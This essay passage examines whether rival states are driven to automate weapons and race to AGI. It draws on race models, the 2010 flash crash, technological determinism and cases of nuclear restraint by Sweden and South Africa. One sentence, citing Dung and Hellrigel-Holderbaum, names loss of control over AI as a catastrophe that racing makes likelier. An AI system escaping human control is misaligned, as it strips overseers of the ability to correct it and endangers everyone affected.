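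Violations of limits on autonomy are especially hard to detect. An inspector can count drones but cannot tell from the count whether an operator approved each attack. A state could remove the approval step with new software, and it could be a very long time before anyone noticed. Jervis suggests inspection and breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can check the other's conduct before risking much.

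### Racing to the precipice

Knowing more about a rival does not always help, however. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

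A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds an AI that works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster with n teams and enmity e is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. Disaster becomes more likely with more teams or more enmity, and less likely with a larger μ. With full enmity (e = 1) and a μ of 2, two teams would take every precaution, but five teams would face a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

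Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
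| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, so a disaster is likely only if the winner, and therefore every other team, is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners if the runner-up is close behind. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge when skill matters a lot, as in the first two rows, but safer when skill matters little and enmity is low, as in the last row.

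This is compatible with the argument for detecting cheats, because knowing what a rival is doing helps in the repeated game, while the danger in the race comes from knowing how capable a rival is. An inspection could reveal both, showing a state that its rival still requires human approval for every attack and that the rival's automatic system is nearly ready. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas leave out the main benefit of inspection, because the teams in the race have no agreement to protect, but the paper does note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

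The race is also an imperfect model of military automation, because military automation has no finishing line and most accidents would be much smaller than a disaster for everyone. But armed forces do sometimes cut corners on safety. The US armed forces planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow problem in the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, but carried out only 33. In April 2000 the problem caused a crash that killed 19 service members. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* quotes the programme's manager as saying that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. The pressure came from a budget, so armed forces may rush unsafe systems into service even without a rival.

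### The flash crash

Stock markets have already had a race for speed that went wrong. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9 per cent, mostly within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss. Chilton (2010), a member of the commission that regulates American futures markets, wrote in *Crash Cart* that the crash had no single cause. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous and buyers were becoming scarce when one firm used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion. The shock spread to other markets within minutes. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* quotes the regulators' finding that automated programs can "quickly erode liquidity" when they interact, meaning that buyers and sellers disappear.

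At 2:45 that afternoon, an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange where those contracts traded, paused trading in them for five seconds, which helped to end the fall. Prices steadied and then began to rise, although the algorithm kept selling for another six minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

Shares in individual companies were harder to pause because many exchanges trade them. *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers*, a bulletin from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, explains that some exchanges halted or slowed trading in certain shares that afternoon. Other exchanges were not bound by those halts and kept trading, sometimes at drastically lower prices. An exchange that stopped alone could lose business without stopping the fall in prices, much like a state that holds back alone.

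The regulator solved this by requiring every American exchange, from June 2010, to pause trading in a large company's shares if their price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. In 2013 a new system replaced these pauses, preventing trades outside a band around the recent price. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made it permanent, citing evidence that it had reduced extreme swings in prices. The system had needed several repairs before then. For example, inaccurate reference prices had triggered needless pauses, and turmoil in August 2015 had exposed further problems.

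Traders still competed on speed, because the rules let machines trade at any speed until prices move too far. Rival armed forces could in principle agree on similar limits, but they have no regulator to impose them. Markets can also undo some of the damage, while a missile strike cannot be reversed. After the crash, the exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60 per cent or more away from those just before the fall.

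In 2018, Paul Scharre drew the comparison with war, warning in Foreign Policy that battlefields have no circuit breakers. According to Rodriguez's summary of an interview with him, Scharre considers a complete ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic but circuit breakers vital.

The flash crash is good evidence that automated systems can produce a result none of their owners wanted. It is weaker evidence about war, because trading programs interact all day, while the weapons of rival states seldom exchange fire, and missiles take time to arrive and to reload. The closest military parallel is probably cyberwarfare, where attacks can already happen at machine speed.

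### Is it an arms race?

Scharre worries about this kind of competition but denies that it is an arms race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which two or more rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Normal growth was about 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race was above 10 per cent and sometimes as high as 25. Scharre cites an estimate that the United States spent $5 billion on military AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its defence budget. He adds that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

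The figure shows that AI was not driving a surge in defence spending. Spending on AI may still have been growing quickly, since a small item can double every year and remain small. Spending is also a poor measure of automation. If a state can remove human approval with a software update, rivals could automate most of their weapons without spending much more.

Scharre does allow for another kind of race, an "arms race in speed". Biologists use "arms race" in this sense when predators and prey evolve to run faster and faster, with neither gaining on the other. So his disagreement with people who warn of an AI arms race is partly about words, though the choice of words may affect what rivals do. He advises governments not to talk of an arms race, because a rival that hears such talk may rush its own weapons into service without testing them properly. In the stag hunt, the talk could also lower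 a rival's confidence below two-thirds.

### For and against racing

The recent debate about racing mostly concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most capable humans at every kind of thinking. A state could race to build AGI without removing people from decisions to fire weapons, but the two debates depend on the same payoffs.

In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Supporters of racing fear that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. They also say that AGI would bring great benefits and that safety researchers need advanced systems to study. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argued in a 2025 RAND volume that faster development could stabilise relations between rivals.

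Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and dispute the payoffs it assumes. They argue that racing makes catastrophes such as a preventive war or a loss of control over AI more likely, even for the winner, and that the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. They accept that racing may make sense for a state that is certain its rival will race. But they think such certainty is implausible, and that a state can influence its rival's choice through cooperation or deterrence. If they are right, the choice is closer to a stag hunt, in which each side does best to hold back if the other does too, and a state that races because it thinks it must could prompt its rival to race as well.

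Two papers differ on whether a race has begun. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say that China does not yet appear bent on racing to build AI far beyond human ability. They warn that if a race did start, it would speed up the automation of war and leave leaders less time in a crisis. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, call arms race dynamics "already observable", but they are describing AI that armies test in smaller wars and then share with partners. Both could be right, since a government might hurry to get better drones and still be cautious about AGI.

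Dasdan illustrates competitive pressure with the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides rapidly increased their production and use of drones while diplomats discussed limits. War is an extreme case, though, and rivals at peace may behave differently. Two states at war have little reason to trust each other, and neither can wait years for the benefits of restraint.

### Which game is being played

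The answer to whether rivals can be driven into unwanted automation depends on what automation does for each side.

| What automation does | Game | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| It pays whatever the rival does, but both sides would be better off without it | Prisoner's dilemma | Both automate, unless they expect to deal with each other for a long time and can catch cheats quickly |
| It is worse than mutual control for a state that automates alone, but holding back alone is worse still | Stag hunt | Both hold back if they trust each other enough; otherwise both automate |
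| It pays for one side alone, but is disastrous if both do it | Chicken | Each side tries to make the other back down |
| It is too dangerous to pay, whatever the rival does | No dilemma | Both hold back |
| It pays whatever the rival does and does the rival little harm | No dilemma | Both automate, and neither regrets it |

Different weapons can belong in different rows, so a single payoff table for "military AI" would hide the differences between them. An automatic gun that shoots down missiles near a ship poses little threat to a rival that isn't attacking, so it probably belongs in the last row. Software that could find and destroy a rival's missile launchers within minutes would create a situation much closer to a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons might be so dangerous that a state would be worse off even if its rivals didn't do the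 same.

Even for a single weapon, a payoff table leaves out a lot. According to *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article, neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the stag hunt is normally a good fit for the international conflicts scholars use them to explain. These games may also be a poor fit for automation, partly because governments rarely have to choose once, in secret, between full human control and full automation. They can build a system without using it, or wait to see what a rival does.

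A state can wait more safely if it could catch up quickly. If it has already built and tested an automatic mode, it may be able to switch that mode on soon after its rival does. Holding back alone then puts it at little disadvantage, and it has less reason to automate out of fear. But the same preparations make cheating easier and could alarm a rival, which would see that the state could automate by changing one software setting. Being able to catch up also helps little if the rival's first strike destroys the weapons the state had planned to automate.

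## Does competition dictate which technologies are adopted, or do societies choose?

In a payoff table, the options are already given. Both states know what automation would do for them and only have to decide whether to adopt it. Historians and sociologists of technology debate where such options come from and whether they could have been different. Technological determinism is a family of views on which technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Supporters of social shaping think that institutions, interests and values determine which technologies people build and in what form.

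Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the prominent disputes about AI's future are mostly about how much control anyone has over technological change. On their reading, two people can disagree about this even if they agree about what AI systems do. The history of older technologies is therefore relevant to AI autonomy, even though none of those technologies could pick a target.

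### One road for every society

The economist Robert Heilbroner gave the classic defence of technological determinism in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He believed that the steam-mill followed the hand-mill because technology has "one and only one grand avenue of advance". As evidence, he noted that different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that they are working at the same frontier. He also noted that most advances look small in hindsight (nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700, for example) and that scientists can predict in general terms what technology will be able to do decades ahead.

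Heilbroner argued that the order is fixed because people cannot build what they do not yet understand, and because they also need the skill and the industry to make it. Hero of Alexandria had a small steam engine in antiquity, but only as a toy. A useful engine needed large iron cylinders cast with some accuracy, and James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton still struggled to make the piston fit. Other industries then had to adapt their products to the new machine, which took specialised firms and a great deal of capital.

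Some people now say the same about AI. *The future of AI is already written*, published by Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and bans to barriers that delay the water but do not stop it. Its evidence includes the language model GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, only about two years after enough computing power became available. In a reply for the Cosmos Institute, a critic agrees that people who see the same technology often think of the same next step, but denies that this fixes the whole order in which technologies are developed. For example, engineers can work on cyberdefences without first inventing cyberattacks.

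The economist Matt Clancy takes a more moderate position. According to Progress Forum's *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, he thinks a different history would have changed the timing, sequence and details of inventions but led to broadly similar kinds of technology. That may well be right, but when governments discuss autonomous weapons, they argue mostly about timing and details. Even if every possible history contains armed drones and image recognition, whether a drone waits for an operator's approval is a detail that could differ.

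A sequence of inventions is also weak evidence that each step was inevitable. A prerequisite limits how early an invention can come, but having it does not oblige anyone to take the next step. There may also have been other routes to the same invention. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes a project to put all major inventions on a timeline and draw the connections between them, one of which runs from the revolver to the film camera. In the 1880s the French scientist Étienne-Jules Marey did photograph birds in flight with a camera shaped like a gun, but people could probably have invented film without revolvers.

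Heilbroner was cautious. His essay covers technologies of production and sets war aside, and he said his evidence fell well short of proof. He also accepted that societies influence where technology advances. Manufacturing with interchangeable parts began in France and later appeared independently in England, but it attracted little government or market interest and did not catch on in either country. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. Heilbroner concluded that determinism belongs to a particular period, in which markets and science had unleashed technical change and public control of it was still rudimentary. He left open the possibility that stronger institutions could end that period.

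### How competition can decide for everyone

Heilbroner saw markets as the main force pushing societies along the road. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works at Google DeepMind, adds war as another. In a 2015 article, he treats determinism as a matter of degree that depends on how far technology develops independently of what people want and how strongly it shapes the way they live.

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe explained that the term "determinism" is used for several different claims. One is that people can build their politics into a design, as the planners of Paris did when they laid out straight boulevards that helped cavalry reach a riot. Another is that a large system can become hard to change once people have invested in it, and a third is that inventions have consequences nobody foresaw. Dafoe's own thesis, which he calls military-economic adaptationism,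 is that military and economic competition confines technological development to certain paths. He answers the old objection that technology only opens a door by saying that competition "forces us through".

The mechanism works like natural selection:

1. Groups of people organise themselves and use technology in different ways, for all sorts of reasons.
2. Some of these ways of living happen to produce more wealth or military power.
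3. Groups that have more of either can expand, and they put pressure on their neighbours.
4. The neighbours copy them or lose resources to them.
5. After many rounds, the surviving groups resemble each other, whether or not anyone wanted this.

Farming is probably the best example of a technology that spread through competition. Evidence suggests that the typical person's health and welfare fell after people took up farming, and stayed low for thousands of years. But farmland feeds many more people per square kilometre than hunting does, so farmers came to outnumber hunters and took much of their land. Nobody had to choose this outcome or even understand it, whereas both players in a prisoner's dilemma see what they are doing.

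Selection of this kind can be very slow. Suppose that societies with some useful new technology start with 1 per cent of the world's resources, and that each year the ratio of their resources to everyone else's grows by a fraction s. They hold half of the total after t years, where

(1 + s)ᵗ = 99

If s is 10 per cent, this takes 48 years. At 2 per cent it takes 232 years, and at 0.2 per cent about 2,300. Meanwhile, a plague, a gifted general or a bad harvest can easily outweigh a small advantage in any one country. Such luck tends to cancel out over many countries and centuries, which is why Dafoe expects the effects of competition to be clearest at large scales and over long periods.

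### Close up and from a distance

Dafoe noticed that scholars who study individual decisions usually conclude that people shape technology, while those who study whole civilisations usually lean towards determinism. He thinks both can be right about their own scale, and compares them to people studying water. Someone who watches ripples will explain them by wind and thrown stones. Someone who records sea levels around the world will find that they follow the Moon, and will be right even without knowing about gravity. Similarly, wars are rare in daily life, so a historian reading a design office's minutes may find no sign of military competition.

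Dafoe's main historical case is Japan. For more than two centuries, its Tokugawa rulers wanted little to do with the outside world and, by his account, let the country lose the ability to make firearms. In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. After about 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. He concludes that Japan could maintain its choice only as long as the West allowed it.

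Japan's case is good evidence that competition can end a society's choice. But the choice lasted over 200 years, about ten times as long as most governments plan for. Dafoe's interviewer pointed out that the sea helped, since a country on the open steppe could not have ignored its neighbours for so long. And Japan lacked a whole industrial economy in 1853, so we can infer little from the episode about what happens to a modern state that goes without one weapon.

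Dafoe also uses an example from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electricity. Britain long relied on small local power stations, which suited its tradition of local government. Dafoe says it gave them up for a national grid around the Second World War, when the costs became excessive. But Parliament had already created the board that built the grid by then, in 1926. The First World War had exposed the weaknesses of the old system, so war played a part, but politicians made the decision in peacetime and chose a public body to do the job. Competition may have made some kind of grid very likely without determining who would own it.

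### Who decides what counts as better?

Competition can select the better technology only if there is some standard of "better", and people often disagree about the standard. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made this argument in a 1984 article about the bicycle. The popular model of the 1870s had an enormous front wheel. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and took nerve to ride. Women and older men thought it was dangerous, and their objections encouraged inventors to try lower designs. Rival bicycles competed for nearly two decades before makers settled on two equal wheels and a chain. Pinch and Bijker call this settling of a dispute "closure".

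The air-filled tyre shows how closure can happen. John Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists, who did not consider vibration a problem, laughed at the tyre until it started winning races. It won among people who already agreed that speed mattered most, and after they had stopped thinking of it as a cure for vibration. A determinist could say that the faster tyre simply won, but that account would leave out both of these conditions.

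Bicycle makers faced no military competition, so weapons are a harder test of social shaping. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance of nuclear missiles. American long-range missiles of about 1960 typically missed by a mile or more, while the best ones of the late 1980s missed by about 100 metres. It would be natural to assume that missiles simply become more accurate as technology improves.

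MacKenzie thinks missile accuracy improved because particular people built organisations to improve it. The engineer Charles Stark Draper and his laboratory at MIT trained officers and students in guidance, promised the armed forces better performance, and won the money to deliver it. Each success made the next promise easier to believe. MacKenzie calls such a trajectory a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people invest in the improvement they all expect. Airlines used similar navigation equipment, but once it was accurate enough to guide an airliner across an ocean, they wanted it to be cheaper and more reliable rather than more accurate.

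There were sound military reasons for accuracy too. A warhead's ability to destroy a hardened missile silo is roughly proportional to

Y^(2/3) / d²

where Y is its explosive yield and d is its typical miss distance. Halving the miss distance helps as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. This advantage matters a great deal to a force that plans to attack silos and very little to one that plans to destroy cities. The US Navy designed its first Polaris submarine missiles mainly to threaten cities, and was content with modest accuracy. Parts of the air force wanted to attack Soviet missiles. The services were therefore arguing about what a nuclear force was for, and the physics could not settle that argument.

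Soviet missiles also became more accurate over these decades, which is what Dafoe would expect of two rivals. MacKenzie's evidence is strong against the idea that accuracy improves by itself, but weaker against the idea that rivalry favours it. He does show how much the pressure depended on people at home, and the same is true of other weapons. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, competition between the services and a "can-do" military culture make American forces too hopeful about new technology, and programme managers exaggerate its promise to obtain funds. An official who says that the enemy leaves no choice may really be worried about losing money to another service.

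In *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, Walton (2019) warns that military historians can fall into deterministic explanations without noticing, especially when they write about "revolutions in military affairs", the periods in which new technology is supposed to have transformed war.

### Momentum and forgetting

Hughes took a position between the two camps. He argued that society strongly influences a young technology, but that a mature system has "momentum" because companies have paid for its plants and equipment, engineers have built careers on it, and customers have arranged their lives around it. A city designed for cars, for example, is hard to turn into one for pedestrians. People who want a different technology should therefore act early, before companies make large investments.

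Dafoe agrees with this advice but suspects that people exaggerate the effect. He thinks the path people took was often simply the most practical one, though some claim that electric cars could have won a century ago with more investment. Momentum can also fade. Maas says the "hardware lottery" in early AI research, in which ideas succeeded or failed depending on whether they suited the computers of the day, did not lock anything in permanently.

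Momentum can also favour human control. If an air force has trained thousands of drone operators, designed its consoles for them and written its rules of engagement around their approval, many people have a stake in keeping those operators. If it instead buys a new fleet with no place for an operator, its later leaders will find it difficult to add one.

In a 1995 article on the "uninvention" of nuclear weapons, MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi questioned the common assumption that an invention cannot be undone. They interviewed weapons designers and found that much of the work depended on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, yet Soviet scientists did not test a copy until 1949. If every state stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons for long enough,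 these skills would be lost as the experienced designers died, and a later government would have to reinvent the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi do not say that it would fail, and it would have the advantage of knowing that a bomb is possible.

Autonomy is probably much harder to uninvent. A program that selects targets can be stored for decades and run exactly as before, provided somebody keeps a suitable computer. An army could still lose the practical knowledge of how to test the program, when to trust it and how to fight alongside it. That loss would delay a return to autonomous weapons, perhaps by months or a few years, but would not prevent it.

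### How hard does competition press?

Competition between states works like natural selection only if the losers disappear, and states seldom do. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal studied the period since 1816 and found that states caught between two rivals were the most likely to disappear, and that conquest has hardly ever ended a state since 1945. She attributes much of this change to a norm against conquest. If she is right, governments have changed the selection process itself by agreeing that a country should no longer cease to exist because it lost a war.

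Even in a more violent age, a single weapon would rarely have decided whether a state survived. Suppose a state fights one major war every 50 years against an equal rival, and the loser disappears one time in five. The state has a 10 per cent chance of disappearing in each war. If lacking a useful weapon makes it lose 55 per cent of its wars instead of half, the risk rises to 11 per cent.

| Share of wars lost | Chance of disappearing in each war | Chance of surviving 500 years |
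|---|---|---|
| 50% (has the weapon) | 10% | 35% |
| 55% (lacks a useful weapon) | 11% | 31% |
| 95% (lacks a decisive weapon) | 19% | 12% |

After five centuries, states with the useful weapon would only slightly outnumber those without it. Only a decisive weapon makes a large difference, and few have been decisive for long. Technology also did not always protect those who had it. In *No True Scotland* (2026), Maas mentions the Sea Peoples, raiders who helped bring down Bronze Age states despite lacking those states' technology.

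Dafoe argues that states adapt to competition before it destroys them. He calls this "vicarious selection", a term he borrows from a historian of aviation. Engineers test a model wing in a wind tunnel and discard bad designs before anyone gets hurt, instead of building aircraft to see which ones crash. In the same way, a defence ministry can imagine losing a war and buy the weapon that would have prevented the defeat. This works much faster than conquest, and it can explain why competition matters even in peacetime.

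But engineers can check wind tunnel results against real flights, whereas defence ministries have few real wars to learn from and no nuclear ones. When they select technologies by imagining the next war, their choices depend on beliefs that come from the same laboratories, services and manufacturers that MacKenzie describes. Over the next ten or twenty years, hardly any state will disappear because it kept people in charge of its weapons. If competition removes people from decisions that soon, it will do so mostly through defeats that states survive and through fear of defeat, which may be unfounded.

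Armies have also been slow to adopt weapons that worked. Hiram Maxim built the first fully automatic machine gun in the 1880s. In an MIT course lecture, *Emerging Technology + International Security*, Lin-Greenberg lists the obstacles to its adoption. Early machine guns had required metalwork that industry could not at first provide, and they offended officers who believed in the gentleman soldier. European armies used machine guns in colonial wars long before they accepted them for wars at home, and acceptance was still slow in the First World War. Competition did not force adoption very quickly. It took about thirty years and a catastrophic war, although a determinist can reply that all these armies accepted the guns in the end.

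In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that such delays depend on how much money a military innovation requires and how much an armed force has to change its training, careers and idea of its main job. Innovations that need only money spread to any country that can afford them, while those that need deep reorganisation spread slowly, and old, successful organisations often find them hardest to adopt. Britain had a flat-decked aircraft carrier by 1918, but only a few navies ever learned to fight with fleets of carriers. Other countries found an ally that had carriers or bought weapons that could threaten them.

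On this theory, different kinds of autonomy should spread at very different speeds. A program that guides a drone through its last kilometre should spread fast because it costs little and barely changes the unit that uses it. Letting software plan a campaign would take authority away from senior officers and change what staff colleges teach, so armies would probably resist it for longer, even if it works.

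Theories of selection face a more general difficulty. Bagg, a political theorist, thinks it quite likely that Darwinian ideas apply to societies, but denies that social scientists must therefore greatly change how they study them. A historian who wants to know why a particular ministry bought a particular missile still has to read the ministry's files.

### Evidence from older societies

Maas has been collecting cases in which societies followed unexpected technological paths, and *No True Scotland* is about whether these cases count as evidence. One is Cahokia, a large, hierarchical society in North America that had no writing. This is unexpected because complex states seem to need writing to record taxes and send orders. According to the Field Museum (2022), some of the largest Indigenous empires in the Americas also had no written language, and in Mesoamerica before the Spanish conquest,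 larger societies did not always have more elaborate writing, mathematics or calendars.

Determinists usually reply that premodern cases do not apply to modern technology. Heilbroner argued this in a later essay, which Maas quotes. He thought that technical change before capitalism was more a matter of chance, because no "economic force field" guided it, and that one can say much more about the path of technology in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. If he is right, Cahokia is weak evidence about modern weapons.

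Maas accepts that recent societies are usually the better guide, but he does not think anyone can draw a sharp line between them and older ones. Historians disagree about what caused the industrial revolution. If the main cause was cheap coal, most earlier technological choices made little difference, but if it was the printing press, a few of them mattered a great deal. Counting only the societies that led to modern industry as truly technological also guarantees that the evidence will show a single path. Maas adds that slow change can make an older society easier to study, because the effects of one invention have time to appear before the next one arrives.

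The surviving record also probably understates the variety. In the second century, the Kushan empire built wooden towers near modern Peshawar that were taller than almost anything in Rome. Lightning repeatedly set them on fire, and nothing is left of them.

Maas argues persuasively that more paths can work than people tend to think. His cases are less useful for deciding whether a society can keep to an unusual path when it faces a rival that took another. The American empires developed out of reach of Europe and Asia, and the sea similarly isolated Japan. When the Spanish arrived, the largest of these American empires fell within a few decades, although smallpox and local enemies contributed heavily to their defeat. Modern rivals have no such isolation and can watch one another by satellite, so an unusual choice about autonomy would have to remain viable while rivals could observe it.

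### What restraint should look like on each account

The accounts lead to different expectations about restraint.

| | Fixed path | Military-economic adaptationism | Social shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can restraint happen? | Only as delay | Yes, where competition is weak or the weapon gives little advantage | Yes, even for useful weapons under rivalry |
| How long can it last? | Until the technology becomes cheap enough for someone else | Until a rival gains a clear advantage, which may take centuries | As long as the institutions behind it do |
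| At what scale? | One laboratory or country | Protected states, or all the main rivals together | A single service, a state or the world |
| What can governments change? | The timing, and how well they prepare | What a rival gains by going ahead | Budgets, careers, military requirements and the standard of success |

Dafoe is less fatalistic than this may suggest. He told 80,000 Hours that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence domestic politics. By his account of competition, anything that reduces the advantage of abandoning restraint should help restraint last longer, including better defences and agreements that rivals can verify.

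Dafoe is more doubtful about steering technology by developing safer inventions first. In principle, engineers could have developed the seat belt before the car. But to do this deliberately, someone has to find two workable paths, predict where each leads, and pick one that others are not already following. Companies would pay well for the ability to do even the first. Dafoe still thinks the approach is important, and says the field of AI safety is based on it.

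The circumstances in which a state abandons restraint can help distinguish the accounts. If it drops a limit soon after a rival wins battles without one, that supports Dafoe. If it drops the limit after a change of minister or a lobbying campaign, while its rivals have done nothing new, the cause is more likely domestic. The hardest case for Dafoe to explain would be a state that held back alone for decades with little disadvantage, which would also count against conditional inevitability. Supporters of social shaping would have the most trouble explaining a weapon that every major power adopted even though every service, party and public opposed it.

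## Which attractive weapons did states give up on their own?

Governments have several times given up weapons that their own officers wanted, although no treaty required it. These decisions test the claim that competition forces states to adopt whatever works, provided the weapon looked useful beforehand and the state had a rival to fear. Most of the well-documented cases involve nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and Hammes allowed exceptions for nuclear weapons to his rule that states adopt what is practical and affordable. The evidence for the most famous older case, Japan's supposed abandonment of firearms, is much weaker.

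### How many countries dropped the bomb

*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts about 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen launched one (another summary of the paper says 16), and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. About two-thirds of the countries that explored a programme therefore never acquired such weapons.

Most of the states that stopped did so early. Fourteen of the 31 never launched a programme, but of the 17 that did, ten succeeded. This fits Hughes's idea that technologies gain momentum as people invest in them.

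The count overstates how often governments chose restraint freely. Iraq's programme, for example, ended with its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed. The count also includes governments that gave up little because they commissioned one study and lost interest. Countries that had a bomb or came close to one are better evidence.

### Sweden puts off the decision

Sweden belonged to no alliance and faced the Soviet Union across the Baltic. In 1954 its commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, called publicly for nuclear weapons, mainly to use against an invasion but also to deter one. Scientists at the defence research agency designed a programme to produce 100 battlefield nuclear weapons. Sweden had its own uranium, and a state-controlled company was building reactors that could supply plutonium as well as civilian power. By 1958 the scientists were confident that they could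 build a bomb.

Jonter (2019), in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, gives Tage Erlander, prime minister from 1946 to 1969, much of the credit for Sweden giving up the bomb. Erlander favoured it at first, but his Social Democratic Party was divided, and the head of its women's federation declared that her members would publicly oppose it. In 1956 he persuaded the party's board to postpone the question for two years, arguing that the government knew too little about the technology and that disarmament talks were under way. Parliament postponed the decision again in 1958, and a party committee then recommended waiting until at least the mid-1960s.

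Both sides could accept delay because it gave opponents time to campaign and let supporters continue technical preparations. Officially, the researchers studied only how to protect Sweden from a nuclear attack, but they also worked on weapon designs and costs.

Support for the bomb fell while the politicians waited. In 1957, 40 per cent of Swedes wanted it and 36 per cent did not. By 1965, 17 per cent wanted it and 69 per cent did not. The armed forces lost their enthusiasm too. The army and navy expected the air force to get most of the nuclear funding, and the air force worried that the bomb would take money from its new fighter. In 1965, the commander-in-chief asked only for research funds and called the decision a political matter.

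American policy also discouraged a Swedish bomb. The United States sold enriched uranium cheaply to countries that promised not to use it for weapons, which made Sweden's own reactor designs look expensive, though they were better suited to producing plutonium. Sweden also came to depend on American missile technology. In 1960 the US National Security Council decided that the United States should be prepared to help Sweden if the Soviet bloc attacked it. Jonter found no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government, but Swedish commanders seem to have concluded that the American nuclear umbrella covered Sweden.

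Sweden formally gave up the option of acquiring nuclear weapons on 19 August 1968, when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without such weapons promise not to acquire them. The government had largely made this choice already. Erlander had told his foreign minister in 1961 that the bomb would make Sweden more vulnerable. Sweden relied instead on conventional forces and on the American help its officers expected.

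That choice has lasted 58 years. *Sweden's Top General Sets Record Straight on Rumors Over Nuclear Weapons Program* (Allen, 2025) quotes Sweden's defence chief, Michael Claesson, denying any plan to restart the programme. The country had joined NATO the year before, so it now has formal allies with nuclear weapons.

Sweden is strong evidence that competitive pressure does not always force a state to adopt an attractive weapon. It was a capable state with a nuclear-armed rival nearby, and it considered nuclear weapons but decided against them, even though its top commander wanted them. The case is weaker evidence about a state that holds back alone, because Swedish officers thought a friendly nuclear power would intervene. Sweden was also still some way from an arsenal in 1968. It had no plant for extracting plutonium and no secure supply of heavy water for its reactors, and it had not finished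 adapting its aircraft to carry bombs.

### South Africa takes its bombs apart

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear arsenal and then destroyed all of it. By 1989 it had six bombs and was working on a seventh. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) gives official estimates of 10 to 18 kilotons each, roughly the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

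The apartheid government feared the Soviet Union and the Soviet-backed Cuban troops in Angola, where South Africa was also fighting. It did not plan to drop its nuclear bombs on them, and the bombs' value depended on alarming the United States at least as much as the Soviet Union. Under a strategy dating from 1978, the government would first keep the arsenal secret. If an enemy threatened South African territory, it would privately tell the United States and other powers about the bombs, hoping they would intervene. If those powers did nothing, it would reveal the weapons publicly, perhaps with an underground test.

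F. W. de Klerk became South Africa's president in September 1989 and told his advisers almost at once that the nuclear weapons programme had to end. The cabinet approved the plan in November, and the order to dismantle the weapons followed in February 1990. De Klerk chose to have the bombs taken apart one at a time, which left the country with a deterrent until the last bomb was gone. Removing half of each bomb first would have disarmed South Africa sooner. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, well after the decision, and de Klerk told parliament about the arsenal only in March 1993.

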